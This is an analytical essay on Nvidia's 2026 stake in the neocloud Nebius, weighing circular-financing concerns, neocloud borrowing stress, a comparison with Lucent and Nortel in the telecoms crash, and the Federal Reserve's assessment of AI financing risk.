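Brendan Burke, a research director at the technology advisory firm Futurum, defended the stake two days after the announcement in *Nebius Designs the Agentic Era of AI Cloud Platforms with NVIDIA Investment* (2026). He argues that Nebius does more than rent out machines. Its Token Factory service runs AI models for customers and charges by the token, a small piece of text, so Nebius keeps more of each payment if it runs the models more efficiently. Burke mentions the worry about circular financing but thinks Nvidia's investments "can have compounding returns" if each token earns more than it costs.

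This is a reasonable account of how Nebius could become a better business than one that only rents out chips, but Burke gives no figures for Token Factory's margins. Nebius's largest contracts have little to do with Token Factory. Roman Chernin, a Nebius co-founder and its chief business officer, said in an interview that customers such as Microsoft and Meta rent bare machines and bring their own software, which limits what Nebius can add (张, *AI云新贵”Nebius CEO：“四层架构”对抗巨头，“只有不断移动才能生存*). Burke holds no shares in the companies involved, but Futurum discloses that it does or has done business with many technology companies, including some in the article.

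Others have defended Nvidia's deals in general. Jan Frederik Slijkerman, a technology strategist at the Dutch bank ING, said in August 2026 that the deals were not "financial engineering" and made strategic sense because they help companies reach more customers (DW, *AI ecosystem's 'circular' investment*, 2026). Goldman Sachs's researchers argued that Nvidia's guarantees provide seed money, and that the size of the eventual returns and the variety of investors don't fit the definition of circular financing. Goldman is one of the firms in Nvidia's $500 billion financing platform, according to 董 in *高盛TMT大会第三天：黄仁勋回击“循环融资”质疑*, so it has an interest in the outcome.

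Nvidia makes so many deals that judging each one separately can miss their combined significance. Fortune pointed out in September 2025, before the large Nebius investment, that many were too small for Nvidia to report individually, even though they might be significant together. The Nebius stake looks fairly ordinary for a company with as much cash as Nvidia, but Nvidia spent 24% of its revenue on equity securities in the first half of fiscal 2027, which looks unusual.

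### Short of money or short of customers

Huang's main argument, which he made to CNBC on 22 October 2026, was that demand for neoclouds was "off the chart" and that they needed much more capital than investors were offering (Robbins, 2026, *Neoclouds Secure Record Funds as Nvidia’s Huang Says More Investment Is Required*). If he is right, Nvidia's money lets neoclouds serve customers who already exist. Huang had an obvious interest in making this argument, since neoclouds would spend much of any new capital on Nvidia's chips.

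Venture capitalists had given neoclouds a record $6.6 billion across 58 deals by late October, Robbins reports, about 50% more than in all of 2025. This is weaker evidence of outside confidence than the total suggests, because Nvidia has invested in both Nscale and Together AI, whose rounds of $2 billion and $800 million made up over 40% of the money. David Yakobovitch, whose firm DataPower Capital also owns stakes in both companies, told Robbins that Huang "has a lot of skin in the game".

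If neoclouds have such good customers, it is odd that investors won't fund them. A neocloud with a firm contract from Microsoft should be able to borrow against it. Lenders may need time to understand a new kind of company, and a guarantee from Nvidia could speed that up. Or they may have looked at the contracts and doubted that the customers would renew, in which case the shortage of capital partly reflects doubts about future demand.

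Neoclouds lacked more than money. Huang said that Nscale needed only working capital, but some of its sites had suffered delays, equipment failures and power shortages, according to 金融界's *新云厂商终将跨过难关”！黄仁勋谈Nscale赶工困境，强调AI算力需求依旧强劲* (2026). Chernin had said in the summer that ten times the capital would help Nebius build data centres faster, but not within the next six months. This fits the estimate that Nvidia's investment induced few extra chip orders in 2026.

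Elon Musk was far more pessimistic than Huang. He warned in October that more than 200 neoclouds could face widespread failure or mergers (Liang, 2026, *Elon Musk, Jensen Huang clash over neocloud survival*). Musk's company SpaceX competes with neoclouds by selling computing capacity, although Nvidia has invested in SpaceX too. Yakobovitch also expects a wave of mergers, with companies such as Meta and Microsoft buying neoclouds "at big discounts".

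Musk and Huang could both be right. Many neoclouds could fail while demand for computing stays strong, if larger companies take over their customers and machines. Shareholders in the failed neoclouds, sometimes including Nvidia, would then lose money even though the chips stayed in use.

### Loyalty to Nvidia's chips

Khan also objects that the investment "locks" Nebius into Nvidia's hardware for the next decade. If AMD or one of the hyperscalers produced a cheaper or more efficient chip, Nebius would find it nearly impossible to switch, which would benefit Nvidia but hurt Nebius's other shareholders.

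The announced terms don't commit Nebius to using only Nvidia's chips. Nebius was also loyal to Nvidia long before the March 2026 deal. Oninvest's *The Secret of Nebius* traces the company's early access to new GPUs to ties that began at Yandex, a major Nvidia customer until 2022.

Customer contracts may tie neoclouds to Nvidia's chips more than Nvidia's investments do. CoreWeave told US regulators that its customers' contracts require Nvidia GPUs, according to Capacity. If Nebius's contracts are similar, it could not easily switch to other chips even if Nvidia sold its shares. Nvidia probably gained more from helping an already loyal customer grow than from making it more loyal. This fits Dey's idea of a hedge, in this case against the hyperscalers' own chips.

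### Exposure to weak borrowers

Other critics worry more about who is paying than about whether demand is real. In *Nvidia, CoreWeave, and Nebius*, IO Fund, a firm that sells research on technology stocks, sees warning signs in neoclouds' circular financing because neoclouds lack the cash that big technology companies have. Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* describes the risk to the supplier, which loses both its investment and future sales if the customer gets into trouble.

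Gary Tan, a portfolio manager at Allspring Global Investments, gave DW the main counterargument in August 2026. He accepted that AI companies depend on one another but said the strong finances of the largest ones reduced the near-term risk. Slijkerman agreed and saw no risk to the industry as a whole. Both were discussing Nvidia's deals in general. Allspring may well own shares in some of the companies involved.

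Their reply is convincing about Nvidia's survival but less so about its sales, because a supplier with plenty of cash can absorb a bad investment and still lose the customer's next order. Tan worried mainly about interest rates. AI companies expect most of their profits years from now, so higher rates make those profits worth less today, and they also make borrowing more expensive for companies like Nebius.

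The Nebius stake adds little to this danger, since $2 billion is about two and a half days of Nvidia's operating income in the October quarter. AI labs are a much larger exposure. Kress told analysts in August that demand from the labs would make up about a quarter of Nvidia's business the following year, Fortune reported.

### How Nvidia's defence changed

Nvidia's executives defended its investments confidently until the autumn. In August Kress predicted "excellent" returns. According to 董, Huang told a Goldman Sachs conference in September that Nvidia put in $1 and got back $100, and joked that if this was circular financing, Nvidia should do more of it. He added that Nvidia checked that a company had real contracts before investing, and that he had seen $100 billion of them.

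Huang's ratio doesn't match Nvidia's accounts. In the six months to July 2026, Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on equity securities and had revenue of about $178 billion. That is roughly $4 of revenue for each dollar invested, even counting sales to companies it had never funded. Nebius will probably pay Nvidia about $8 in 2026 for each dollar of the March investment. If Nebius completes all 5 gigawatts by 2030, the figure would be $60–88. Huang may have been thinking of a longer period or a few successful investments.

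Even if the ratio were 100 to one, it would not refute the critics. If customers ordered the chips only because Nvidia invested, its investment created a great deal of demand, as the critics claim. Huang's point about contracts is much stronger, provided that the customers are not part of the circular financing.

Kress was more cautious on 17 November, in Nvidia's first earnings call after Huang resigned. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that the board chair linked the resignation to personal behaviour that broke the company's code of conduct. *英伟达临时CEO：未来投资AI供应链将更“审慎”和“严谨”* (钛媒体) reports Kress's remarks on financing. Kress said that Nvidia was proud of its support for AI companies so far, but that the market was maturing and other sources of money had appeared, so Nvidia had to study rigorously whether future investments,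 commitments and guarantees were the right ones. Kress added that customers without an investment-grade credit rating, including listed neoclouds, would first need firm buyers for the computing.

Less than four weeks earlier, Huang had said that neoclouds could not find nearly enough capital. Both statements may be true, but of different companies. Nebius could raise billions from ordinary investors, whereas Firmus had just failed to sell its shares. If that pattern holds, the neoclouds that most need Nvidia's money are the ones other investors have least confidence in.

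Nebius would probably have passed Kress's test in March 2026, because it already had the Microsoft contract and had sold out its available capacity. If Nvidia checked contracts before investing, as Huang said, the test is less new than it seems.

The Korean news site inews24 reported that Nvidia's commitments to neoclouds fell from $36 billion to $32 billion in the October quarter, while its guarantees rose. The commitments take effect only when a neocloud has financed its equipment and started operating the data centre. Nvidia says some commitments can shrink or lapse, so the decline doesn't show that it had become stricter.

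### Nebius's answer

Nebius's executives have mostly answered the critics by talking about demand. In September 2026 Volozh predicted that demand for computing would exceed supply until 2028, according to *Nebius-Aktie* (Schleu, 2026). Chernin rejected the idea of a bubble in his interview. He argued that AI infrastructure was still at an early stage, because coding was the only use of AI that had really worked at scale and large companies had applied AI to only a few percent of their business.

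Chernin's argument could also worry an investor. If coding is the only use that works at scale, Nebius needs other uses to succeed before its current chips wear out or become obsolete. AI's progress since then makes that more likely, but customers still might not rent from Nebius. Neither man's answer addresses what Nvidia's $2 billion changed.

### What the share prices show

Investors reacted strongly to Nvidia's financing twice more in July 2026, once by buying Nebius and once by selling Nvidia.

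| News in 2026 | Reaction | New money for Nebius |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia invests in Nebius, March | Nebius up about 15% | $2 billion |
| Filing shows Nvidia's 9.3% stake in Nebius, July | Nebius up 19% | None |
| Reports that Nvidia may support OpenAI, July | Nvidia down 4.5% by late morning | None |

The July filing added roughly $9 billion to Nebius's market value, compared with about $3.6 billion on the morning of the investment itself. Some buyers may have thought that Nvidia had bought more shares. Others may have wanted a bargain, since the price had fallen about 35% from its June peak, according to The Moscow Times. Buyers could have had either motive without learning anything new about demand for Nebius's computers.

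Nvidia's shares fell 4.5% later that month after The Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg reported that it might guarantee $250 billion for OpenAI's Ohio data centre, more than twice what it eventually agreed to. Axios put Nvidia's market value at around $5 trillion, so the fall was worth about $225 billion. Investors are very unlikely to have expected Nvidia to lose nearly the whole guarantee, so they were probably also reconsidering how much of OpenAI's demand depended on Nvidia. Technology shares also fell generally in late July.

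The bond market gives a clearer measure of the risk because bondholders get no share of the profit from extra chip sales, so they care mainly about whether Nvidia can repay them. The price of credit default swaps, which insure investors against a default on Nvidia's bonds, had its largest one-day rise since active trading began the previous November. The rise doesn't mean that bondholders thought a default was likely.

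A rise in Nebius's shares cannot show whether demand is real, because supporters and critics of the deal would both expect it. If customers want more computing than Nebius can build, Nvidia's $2 billion helps it serve them sooner and raises its future profits. The shares should also rise if Nvidia is propping up a weak customer, because investors value a rich supplier that will keep funding the company.

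A company's share price can also fall while its sales are strong. Chernin recalled that Nebius's shares fell about 40% in the week in early 2025 when the Chinese lab DeepSeek released a cheap, capable AI model, because investors feared that AI would need fewer chips. He said Nebius's sales that week were its best ever.

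## What would happen if AI demand slowed

If customers wanted less AI computing, neoclouds would be affected first, because their prices would fall and some customers would not renew. Neoclouds would then struggle to borrow and would order fewer chips. Nvidia would lose sales, its stakes in neoclouds would lose value, and it might have to pay landlords and lenders under its guarantees. Most of this could happen with Nebius too. But the announced terms include no Nvidia guarantee of Nebius's debts or leases, so the most Nvidia can lose directly is its stake.

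| Step | Nebius | Nvidia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rents fall or customers leave | Loses revenue, at first mostly from customers on short contracts | Pays for unsold capacity at some other neoclouds |
| Lenders pull back | Delays or cancels new sites | Gets more requests for support |
| Chip orders drop | Buys less from Nvidia | Loses sales and may have to write down inventory |
| Neocloud shares fall | Raises less money for each share it sells | Loses up to the full value of its Nebius stake |
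| Tenants and borrowers default | Could default itself, with no known Nvidia guarantee behind it | Pays other companies' landlords and lenders |

### How the losses would spread

A fall in GPU rental prices would take time to hurt Nebius. It had $38.7 billion of contracted revenue at the end of September 2026, most of it probably from Microsoft and Meta and presumably at fixed prices. Startups that rent GPUs for short periods would be the first to leave or ask for lower prices. Meta would also have to buy any capacity in some of Nebius's new clusters that other customers didn't want, up to the limit in its contract.

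Slower demand would hurt new contracts sooner. Nebius expected contracts like those it signed in the third quarter to bring in enough revenue to cover its investment in 19 months. At half the rent this would take 38 months, and longer after running costs. Nebius would probably still earn its money back if the chips stay useful for four to six years, as Nvidia maintains, but it would not if they last only the two to three years that Michael Burry estimates.

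Early in a slowdown, before anyone had defaulted, Nvidia would start paying some other neoclouds under its capacity commitments. The payments would total at most $8 billion a year, which Nvidia could easily afford while its own sales held up.

Lenders would probably react before most contracts expired, because they lend to neoclouds against future rent and chips, and both would be worth less. Nebius has also sold about $14 billion of convertible notes since the start of 2025. Holders swap these for shares only if the shares are worth more than the repayment. If the share price is too low for that, Nebius has to repay the notes in cash when they mature, although the ones it sold in September 2025 aren't due until 2030 and 2032.

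Nebius could respond by building less. It plans to spend $40–45 billion in 2027 and expects customer prepayments and secured loans to cover all but $6–11 billion. If 60% of the spending would have gone to Nvidia, cancelling only the uncovered part would reduce Nvidia's orders by $3.6–6.6 billion, and cancelling all of it would reduce them by $24–27 billion. The larger cut would lower Nvidia's gross profit by $18–20 billion, nine or ten times what Nvidia paid for its warrant. Nvidia's main exposure to Nebius is therefore as a supplier, and it would have that exposure even if it had never invested.

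If Nvidia's sales fell by a third from their October-quarter level, it would lose about $29 billion of gross profit every quarter. Nvidia has also committed to $390 billion of purchases from its suppliers, more than three years of production costs at that quarter's rate. It may be able to delay or cancel some of these purchases, but it would probably have to write down parts it no longer needed. Cisco wrote off more than $2 billion of inventory in 2001 for this reason.

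Nvidia's equity portfolio was worth $99 billion in July. If it lost half its value, the loss would be about $50 billion, less than Nvidia's operating income in the October quarter. The loss would reduce reported profit without using cash. The Nebius shares and warrant were worth about $2.4 billion at the 16 November price, so they could add little to such a loss.

Claims on guarantees would probably come last, because a tenant has to stop paying first. GPU makers also often guarantee the resale value of chips that secure loans, according to 樊's account of the Federal Reserve's November report. Suppose a neocloud owes a bank $70 million on GPUs, and the chipmaker has guaranteed a resale value of $60 million. If the neocloud defaults in a slump and the GPUs sell for $30 million, the chipmaker owes the bank $30 million and the bank loses $10 million. Used chips would be cheapest when many neoclouds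 were failing, so the chipmaker would owe the most when its own sales were weakest. The used chips would also compete with its new ones.

Nvidia's exposure under its largest guarantee, $105 billion for OpenAI's Ohio site, would depend heavily on when a slump came. The guarantee takes effect in phases, the first due in fiscal 2029. A slump in 2027 would leave most of it inactive, and the site might never be finished. If the slump came in 2030, Nvidia could be liable for several phases at once.

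### The October 2026 sell-off

Neoclouds had a partial test of this sequence in October 2026, when investors lost confidence in their borrowing. On 8 October, CoreWeave's shares fell 7%, Nebius's fell 6% and Oracle's fell 5%. Oracle is a large software company that borrows heavily to build data centres. Shares in cloud software companies barely moved that day, and Moadel (2026), in *CoreWeave Sinks 7% as Financed AI Buildout Names Sell Off*, attributes the difference to how the companies whose shares fell had paid for their expansion.

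The selling got worse the following week. *Shares of Oracle, neoclouds drop on CoreWeave debt concerns* (Deutscher, 2026) reports another fall in shares on 14 October. CoreWeave's chief executive tried to reassure investors by pointing to the company's large backlog of contracts, but its shares and bonds dropped again the next day, according to Reuters' *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026). Parekh reports that CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN each lost 15–20% within a week, and that the yield on CoreWeave's bonds passed 15%.

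A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it at today's price and holds it until the borrower repays. When the price falls, the yield rises. CoreWeave's interest payments on its existing bonds stayed the same, but it would probably have had to offer close to 15% on new ones. A neocloud that borrows $700 million pays $49 million a year in interest at 7% and $105 million at 15%. Projects that are profitable at 7% may lose money at 15%, even with the same customer paying the same rent. *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (Phillips and Peck, 2026) describes CoreWeave as an early warning for AI investments generally.

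There is little sign that weaker demand caused the sell-off. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter that ended on 25 October was 20% higher than in the previous quarter, and customers who signed with Nebius in the third quarter were paying high prices, often in advance. Chip orders take months to become sales, so a sudden change in October would not yet have shown up in Nvidia's revenue. Still, lenders seem to have lost confidence while customers kept buying. A financing squeeze can therefore begin without a fall in rents, and it could reduce chip orders by itself.

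Some neoclouds lost access to funding. Lambda and Firmus pulled or postponed their share sales, and Nscale had publicly filed for one but had not gone ahead with it, according to Parekh. CoreWeave's chief executive privately blamed younger companies such as Firmus for hurting the industry's reputation.

Nebius could still borrow, but for a shorter time. Its $3.5 billion Citi facility was a 364-day bridge loan, which provides money until a company can replace it with longer-term debt, according to the newsletter *Neoclouds Stack* (Second Order by TKN, 2026). The newsletter describes the market for high-yield bonds, which riskier companies sell, as closed until after the US midterm elections in November. If Nebius draws on the facility, it will have to repay or replace the money within a year, before the data centres it builds have earned back their cost. Growing companies commonly get into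 trouble this way, although $3.5 billion is manageable for a company that expects $10 billion of customer prepayments in 2026.

Any recovery in Nebius's shares was brief, because they fell by about 31% after the third-quarter results in November. That fall had separate causes: a revenue forecast that disappointed investors and a very large spending plan for 2027.

Nvidia reacted by offering more help. Parekh reports that it discussed an investment in Firmus and began to offer neoclouds shorter-term credit support for a smaller cut of their revenue. He also repeats a comparison of Nvidia to a central bank, which lends to sound banks when nobody else will. That approach works if investors have panicked about companies with good customers, but it works badly in a real slump, because Nvidia can't create money as a central bank can and earns its money largely from the AI companies that would need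 rescuing.

### Lucent and Nortel

The best-known case of suppliers funding their customers ended in the telecoms crash of 2000–2002. New US telephone and internet companies were building networks before they had many subscribers, and equipment makers competed to lend them the money. By September 2000, Lucent had committed about $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees to its customers, though the customers had not yet drawn most of it. Nortel, its Canadian rival, had committed roughly $3 billion, according to commonly cited figures.

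The collapse of Winstar, which used rooftop antennas to connect office buildings, shows how supplier financing can fail. In 1998 Lucent, its equipment supplier, agreed to finance up to $2 billion of Winstar's purchases. Winstar did not earn enough to repay its debts, so it depended on new borrowing, which became scarce when technology shares fell in 2000. In April 2001 Lucent refused to lend it more, and Winstar filed for bankruptcy owing Lucent about $700 million.

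A US appeals court later upheld a finding that Lucent had used its power as a lender to make Winstar buy equipment long before Winstar needed it. These orders helped Lucent meet its sales targets. Nothing comparable is known about Nvidia and Nebius. Nebius had sold out its capacity when Nvidia invested, and Nvidia received no board seat or right to demand repayment.

As other customers failed, Lucent and Nortel lost both the money they had lent and future sales. Lucent's annual revenue dropped from $33.8 billion in fiscal 2000 to $12.3 billion in fiscal 2002, although part of the decline came from spinning off its chip business. Nortel's fell from about $30 billion in 2000 to about $11 billion in 2002. Larger carriers that had not borrowed from either company also stopped buying, so the loans were not the only cause of these declines. Nortel survived until 2009, further weakened by an accounting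 scandal.

Relative to revenue, Nvidia's support for customers is now in the same range as Lucent's.

| Support for customers | Amount, $ billion | Annual revenue, $ billion | Share of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lucent's loans and guarantees, September 2000 | 8.1 | 33.8 | 24% |
| Nortel's customer financing, 2000 | About 3 | About 30 | About 10% |
| Nvidia's guarantees and capacity commitments, October 2026, without the Ohio site | 45 | 362 | 12% |
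| The same, with the Ohio site | 150 | 362 | 41% |
| Nvidia's March 2026 investment in Nebius | 2 | 362 | 0.6% |

The Nvidia figures exclude $20 billion of leases that the company expects to pass on and, except in the last row, the equity it has already bought. They also give all promises equal weight, although the Ohio guarantee covers 20-year leases that have not begun and Lucent's customers could draw on their loans within a few years. Given these limits, Nvidia's commitments look moderate unless OpenAI is included, in which case they look very large.

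Lucent lent money to its customers, while Nvidia buys stakes in its own. A stake doesn't have to be repaid, so it can't push a customer into default as Lucent's loans could, and a sudden chain of defaults is less likely. But the stakes are no safer for Nvidia, because shareholders usually recover less than lenders when a company fails.

Nvidia also generates far more cash than Lucent did. Lucent's operations brought in very little cash in fiscal 2000, and rating agencies cut its debt to junk the following year. Nvidia's operations brought in $74.4 billion in six months. If Nvidia had to pay every guarantee and capacity commitment in full, the total would equal about two quarters of operating income at the October rate. That income would fall in a slump, as Lucent's did, but even half of it would cover the total in about a year.

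The amount of optical fibre left unused after the telecoms crash exaggerates the waste. Digging a trench is expensive and extra fibre is cheap, so companies deliberately buried more than they needed. By some estimates, less than 5% of the fibre in American networks carried traffic after the crash, and critics of the telecoms comparison often contrast this with Nvidia's chips, which customers use immediately. But Lucent and Nortel earned most of their money from equipment that sends and switches signals, and carriers installed that equipment as they put the fibre to use.

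Full use of data centres today is also weaker evidence of future demand than it seems. In 2000, internet traffic was roughly doubling each year, but many companies built as though it doubled every hundred days. Neoclouds could also overestimate growth, even with full data centres and paying tenants. A surplus of GPUs would be harder to wait out than the surplus of fibre was, because a GPU is nearly worthless after sitting idle for a decade, whereas fibre from the 1990s was still useful when video services needed it a decade later.

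### The Federal Reserve's assessment

The Federal Reserve first looked closely at AI financing in its *Financial Stability Report* of 13 November 2026. The report describes circular financing as an arrangement in which chipmakers and hyperscalers support loans to smaller AI companies, for example by guaranteeing the resale value of GPUs, and often own shares in the same companies. According to 樊, the Fed concluded that a downturn could hurt the chipmakers and hyperscalers much more than the debts on their balance sheets suggest. Nvidia's deal with Nebius includes shares but no known guarantee, so it fits only half of the Fed's description.

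Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle together had about $800 billion of ordinary debt. The Fed found that they had also promised to pay more than $1 trillion for leases that had not begun and more than $2 trillion under guarantees and contracts (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*). Many of the contracts are take-or-pay, meaning the buyer has to pay even if it no longer wants the goods.

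The $3 trillion is a maximum, not an estimate of losses. Much of it is for rent and electricity that the companies expect to need, and the total counts a dollar due in 2040 the same as a dollar due next year. For that reason, the Fed warned that the total isn't directly comparable with debt. The $3 trillion excludes Nvidia's $2 billion for Nebius, because Nvidia has already paid it and owes nothing more except the warrant's tiny exercise price.

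The Federal Reserve wrote that large technology companies may end up bearing losses from weaker ones, which leaves them more exposed than their accounts suggest, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). This does not mean they could bear those losses comfortably. High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold the riskiest parts of the debt and would lose money too.

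A slowdown would threaten banks less directly, but the largest US bank holding companies have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data centre developers, private lenders and utilities that take part in AI financing. That total includes ordinary lending to companies as financially strong as Microsoft, so the amount at serious risk must be far smaller. The Fed judged the banking system sound and resilient.

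By October 2026, companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt that year for advanced computing, about five times as much as in all of 2023. Such debt made up about 31% of investment-grade borrowing by nonfinancial companies, up from less than 6%. Until 2026, the hyperscalers could pay for most of their building from profits. That was one of the main differences from the telecoms boom, and it is shrinking.

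The 87% figure that news reports often quote from the same report comes from a survey and is not the Fed's own judgement. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked 23 people at banks, brokers, investment funds and advisory firms about the biggest risks to the financial system over the next 12 to 18 months. Twenty of them (87%) named AI, compared with half of the 20 people it asked in the spring. Their worries included AI-driven cyberattacks as well as complex financing and disappointing profits, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026), so the survey doesn't show that 87% expected an AI bust or were worried about circular financing. It took place in September and October, so the neocloud sell-off may have influenced some answers.

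Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, discussed circular financing more directly in a speech on 16 November. Hyperscalers and chipmakers had invested more than $100 billion in AI developers and cloud startups, which used the money to buy computing and chips from their investors, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026). Barr said that the investments were small for the suppliers but essential for the recipients, which would eventually need paying customers to replace their suppliers' money.

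By late 2026, Barr's description did not fit Nebius, because most of its funding that year came from investors and customers other than Nvidia. Firmus is a better example of a company that needs its supplier.

Barr was more worried about hedge funds than about direct losses. Debt still pays for a limited part of the boom and the largest banks have plenty of capital, but many hedge funds borrow heavily to buy shares. A sudden fall in share prices could force them to sell, which would push prices down further and force others to sell too. He added that complicated financing makes this worse because investors can't tell who will bear the losses. Something similar may have happened in October, when fears about CoreWeave's debt spread to Nebius, a company with different lenders and contracts. If AI investments disappoint, Barr also expects less investment and consumer spending, which would slow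 the whole economy.

### Nvidia's credit rating

Nvidia's guarantees are valuable only because lenders trust Nvidia to pay. On 25 November, the rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) warned that it might lower Nvidia's AA credit rating within 90 days. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive earlier that month and then returned, but S&P still had questions about the board (Faisal, 2026, *S&P Puts Nvidia's Credit Rating on Downgrade Watch Over Governance*).

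S&P's reported concerns were about governance. According to Slashdot's *S&P Warns Nvidia's Board May Be Compromised* (2026), S&P questioned the board's oversight of executives and Nvidia's dependence on Huang, and suspected that some directors had served too long to be independent. There is no evidence that Nvidia's support for customers prompted the warning, although S&P may well consider the guarantees when it assesses Nvidia's credit more broadly.

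A downgrade would most likely be one step, to AA−, which is still a very strong rating. It would hardly change the value of Nvidia's guarantees to a landlord. Nebius would be affected even less, since it already has Nvidia's cash and has no known guarantee from Nvidia.

Huang's return may matter more for neoclouds than the rating does. In *Circular Financing Doesn't End with Nvidia* (2026), the economist Dean Baker predicted that demand for Nvidia's chips would fall sharply under a chief executive who was less willing to finance customers. Colette Kress, who ran the company while Huang was away, had promised to be stricter. Huang was back within days of Baker's article, so the prediction may never get a proper test.

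Baker's claim was probably too strong. The six cloud companies that Nvidia is known to support account for roughly 10–15% of its revenue, and some, including Nebius, would have bought most of their chips without that support. The claim is stronger if AI labs are included, because Kress expected them to provide about a quarter of Nvidia's business in 2027. OpenAI in particular relies on both Nvidia's investment and its guarantee.

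### Whether there is a bubble

People who call AI a bubble may mean that companies are building more data centres than customers will pay for, or that investors are paying too much for AI shares. Either can happen without the other. For example, investors can overpay for a neocloud whose machines are always in use, and a company with sensibly priced shares can build too much if its forecasts are wrong. Circular financing could contribute to both problems, by funding orders that customers don't need and by making companies look safer or faster-growing than they are.

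Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) presents the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh's projection that spending on AI infrastructure will total $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032. This averages 3.63% of US GDP a year, a larger share than the railroad, highway or telecoms booms took. Barr said that the cloud companies' cumulative spending and borrowing had not yet passed the totals from the telecoms boom. Both claims can be true because most of the $10.3 trillion has yet to be spent.

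The owners of these data centres would need about $1.3 trillion a year from customers to recover $10.3 trillion over eight years, plus enough to cover electricity and staff. Chips bought near the end of the period could earn back their cost later, so the owners would need somewhat less at first. Even that is far more than neoclouds could collect from each other, so the money has to come from businesses and consumers who find AI worth paying for.

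Officials and economists disagree about how dangerous this is. John Williams, the president of the New York Fed, said in August 2026 that he saw great excitement about a new technology whose benefits investors were struggling to estimate, not a bubble. He was also less worried about the effect of AI borrowing on financial stability because companies with high earnings were managing it, according to The Star's *Furious pace of AI investment on some Fed officials' radar now* (2026). Torsten Slok, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, noted that the data centre boom was less than half as large as the housing boom at its peak of 6.6% of GDP. Williams's view of the borrowing fits Microsoft and Meta, but by October, after both men had spoken, investors were already doubting the weaker borrowers.

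Current demand for computing is strong. Nebius's quarterly revenue has grown more than sixfold in a year, and many of its new customers pay for the machines in advance, which they would be unlikely to do if they expected rental prices to collapse. Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers, which mostly use their own money, are also growing quickly, as is use of the leading AI labs' products, according to Kress.

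Part of this demand still depends on investors. *Circular relationships among AI firms* (Frost, Kansal and colleagues, 2026), a study by Bank for International Settlements staff, examined investments among 1,246 AI companies from 2021 to 2025. By value, 55.2% of investment deals in AI companies included other AI companies as investors. In 46.4% of the deals between AI companies, again by value, an investor was also the recipient's supplier or customer, usually its supplier, as Nvidia is to Nebius.

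These percentages overstate how much money is circular. Frost and colleagues count the full value of a funding round if any AI company investing in it trades with the recipient. Nvidia first invested in Nebius in December 2024, receiving a stake worth about $33 million in a $700 million round. If their data includes that round, the whole $700 million counts as circular, though more than 95% of it came from others. Only 16.1% of the deals between AI companies were circular, so a few very large rounds account for much of the value.

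Frost and colleagues also give an ordinary reason for such deals. A supplier can see how fast its customers are growing and how heavily they use its products, so it may recognise a good company before a bank does. Nvidia's early investment in Nebius fits this explanation, since other investors later provided much more money. But a supplier with better information can still invest for the wrong reason, to keep its own sales growing.

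The Nebius deal therefore adds little to the argument that companies are building too much. It probably led to about $1 billion or less in orders in 2026, and a company as large as Meta had already agreed to pay for much of the capacity. OpenAI's Ohio site is a far better test of the argument, because Nvidia's guarantee is fifty times as large and OpenAI depends on investors.

A low share price reduces how much Nebius can build, even when customers are waiting, because the company relies on selling shares and convertible notes. Its share price has swung widely. In July, its market value rose by roughly $9 billion after a filing that showed no new investment by Nvidia. By mid-November the shares had lost about half their value, although Nebius had signed more customers and raised its prices in between.
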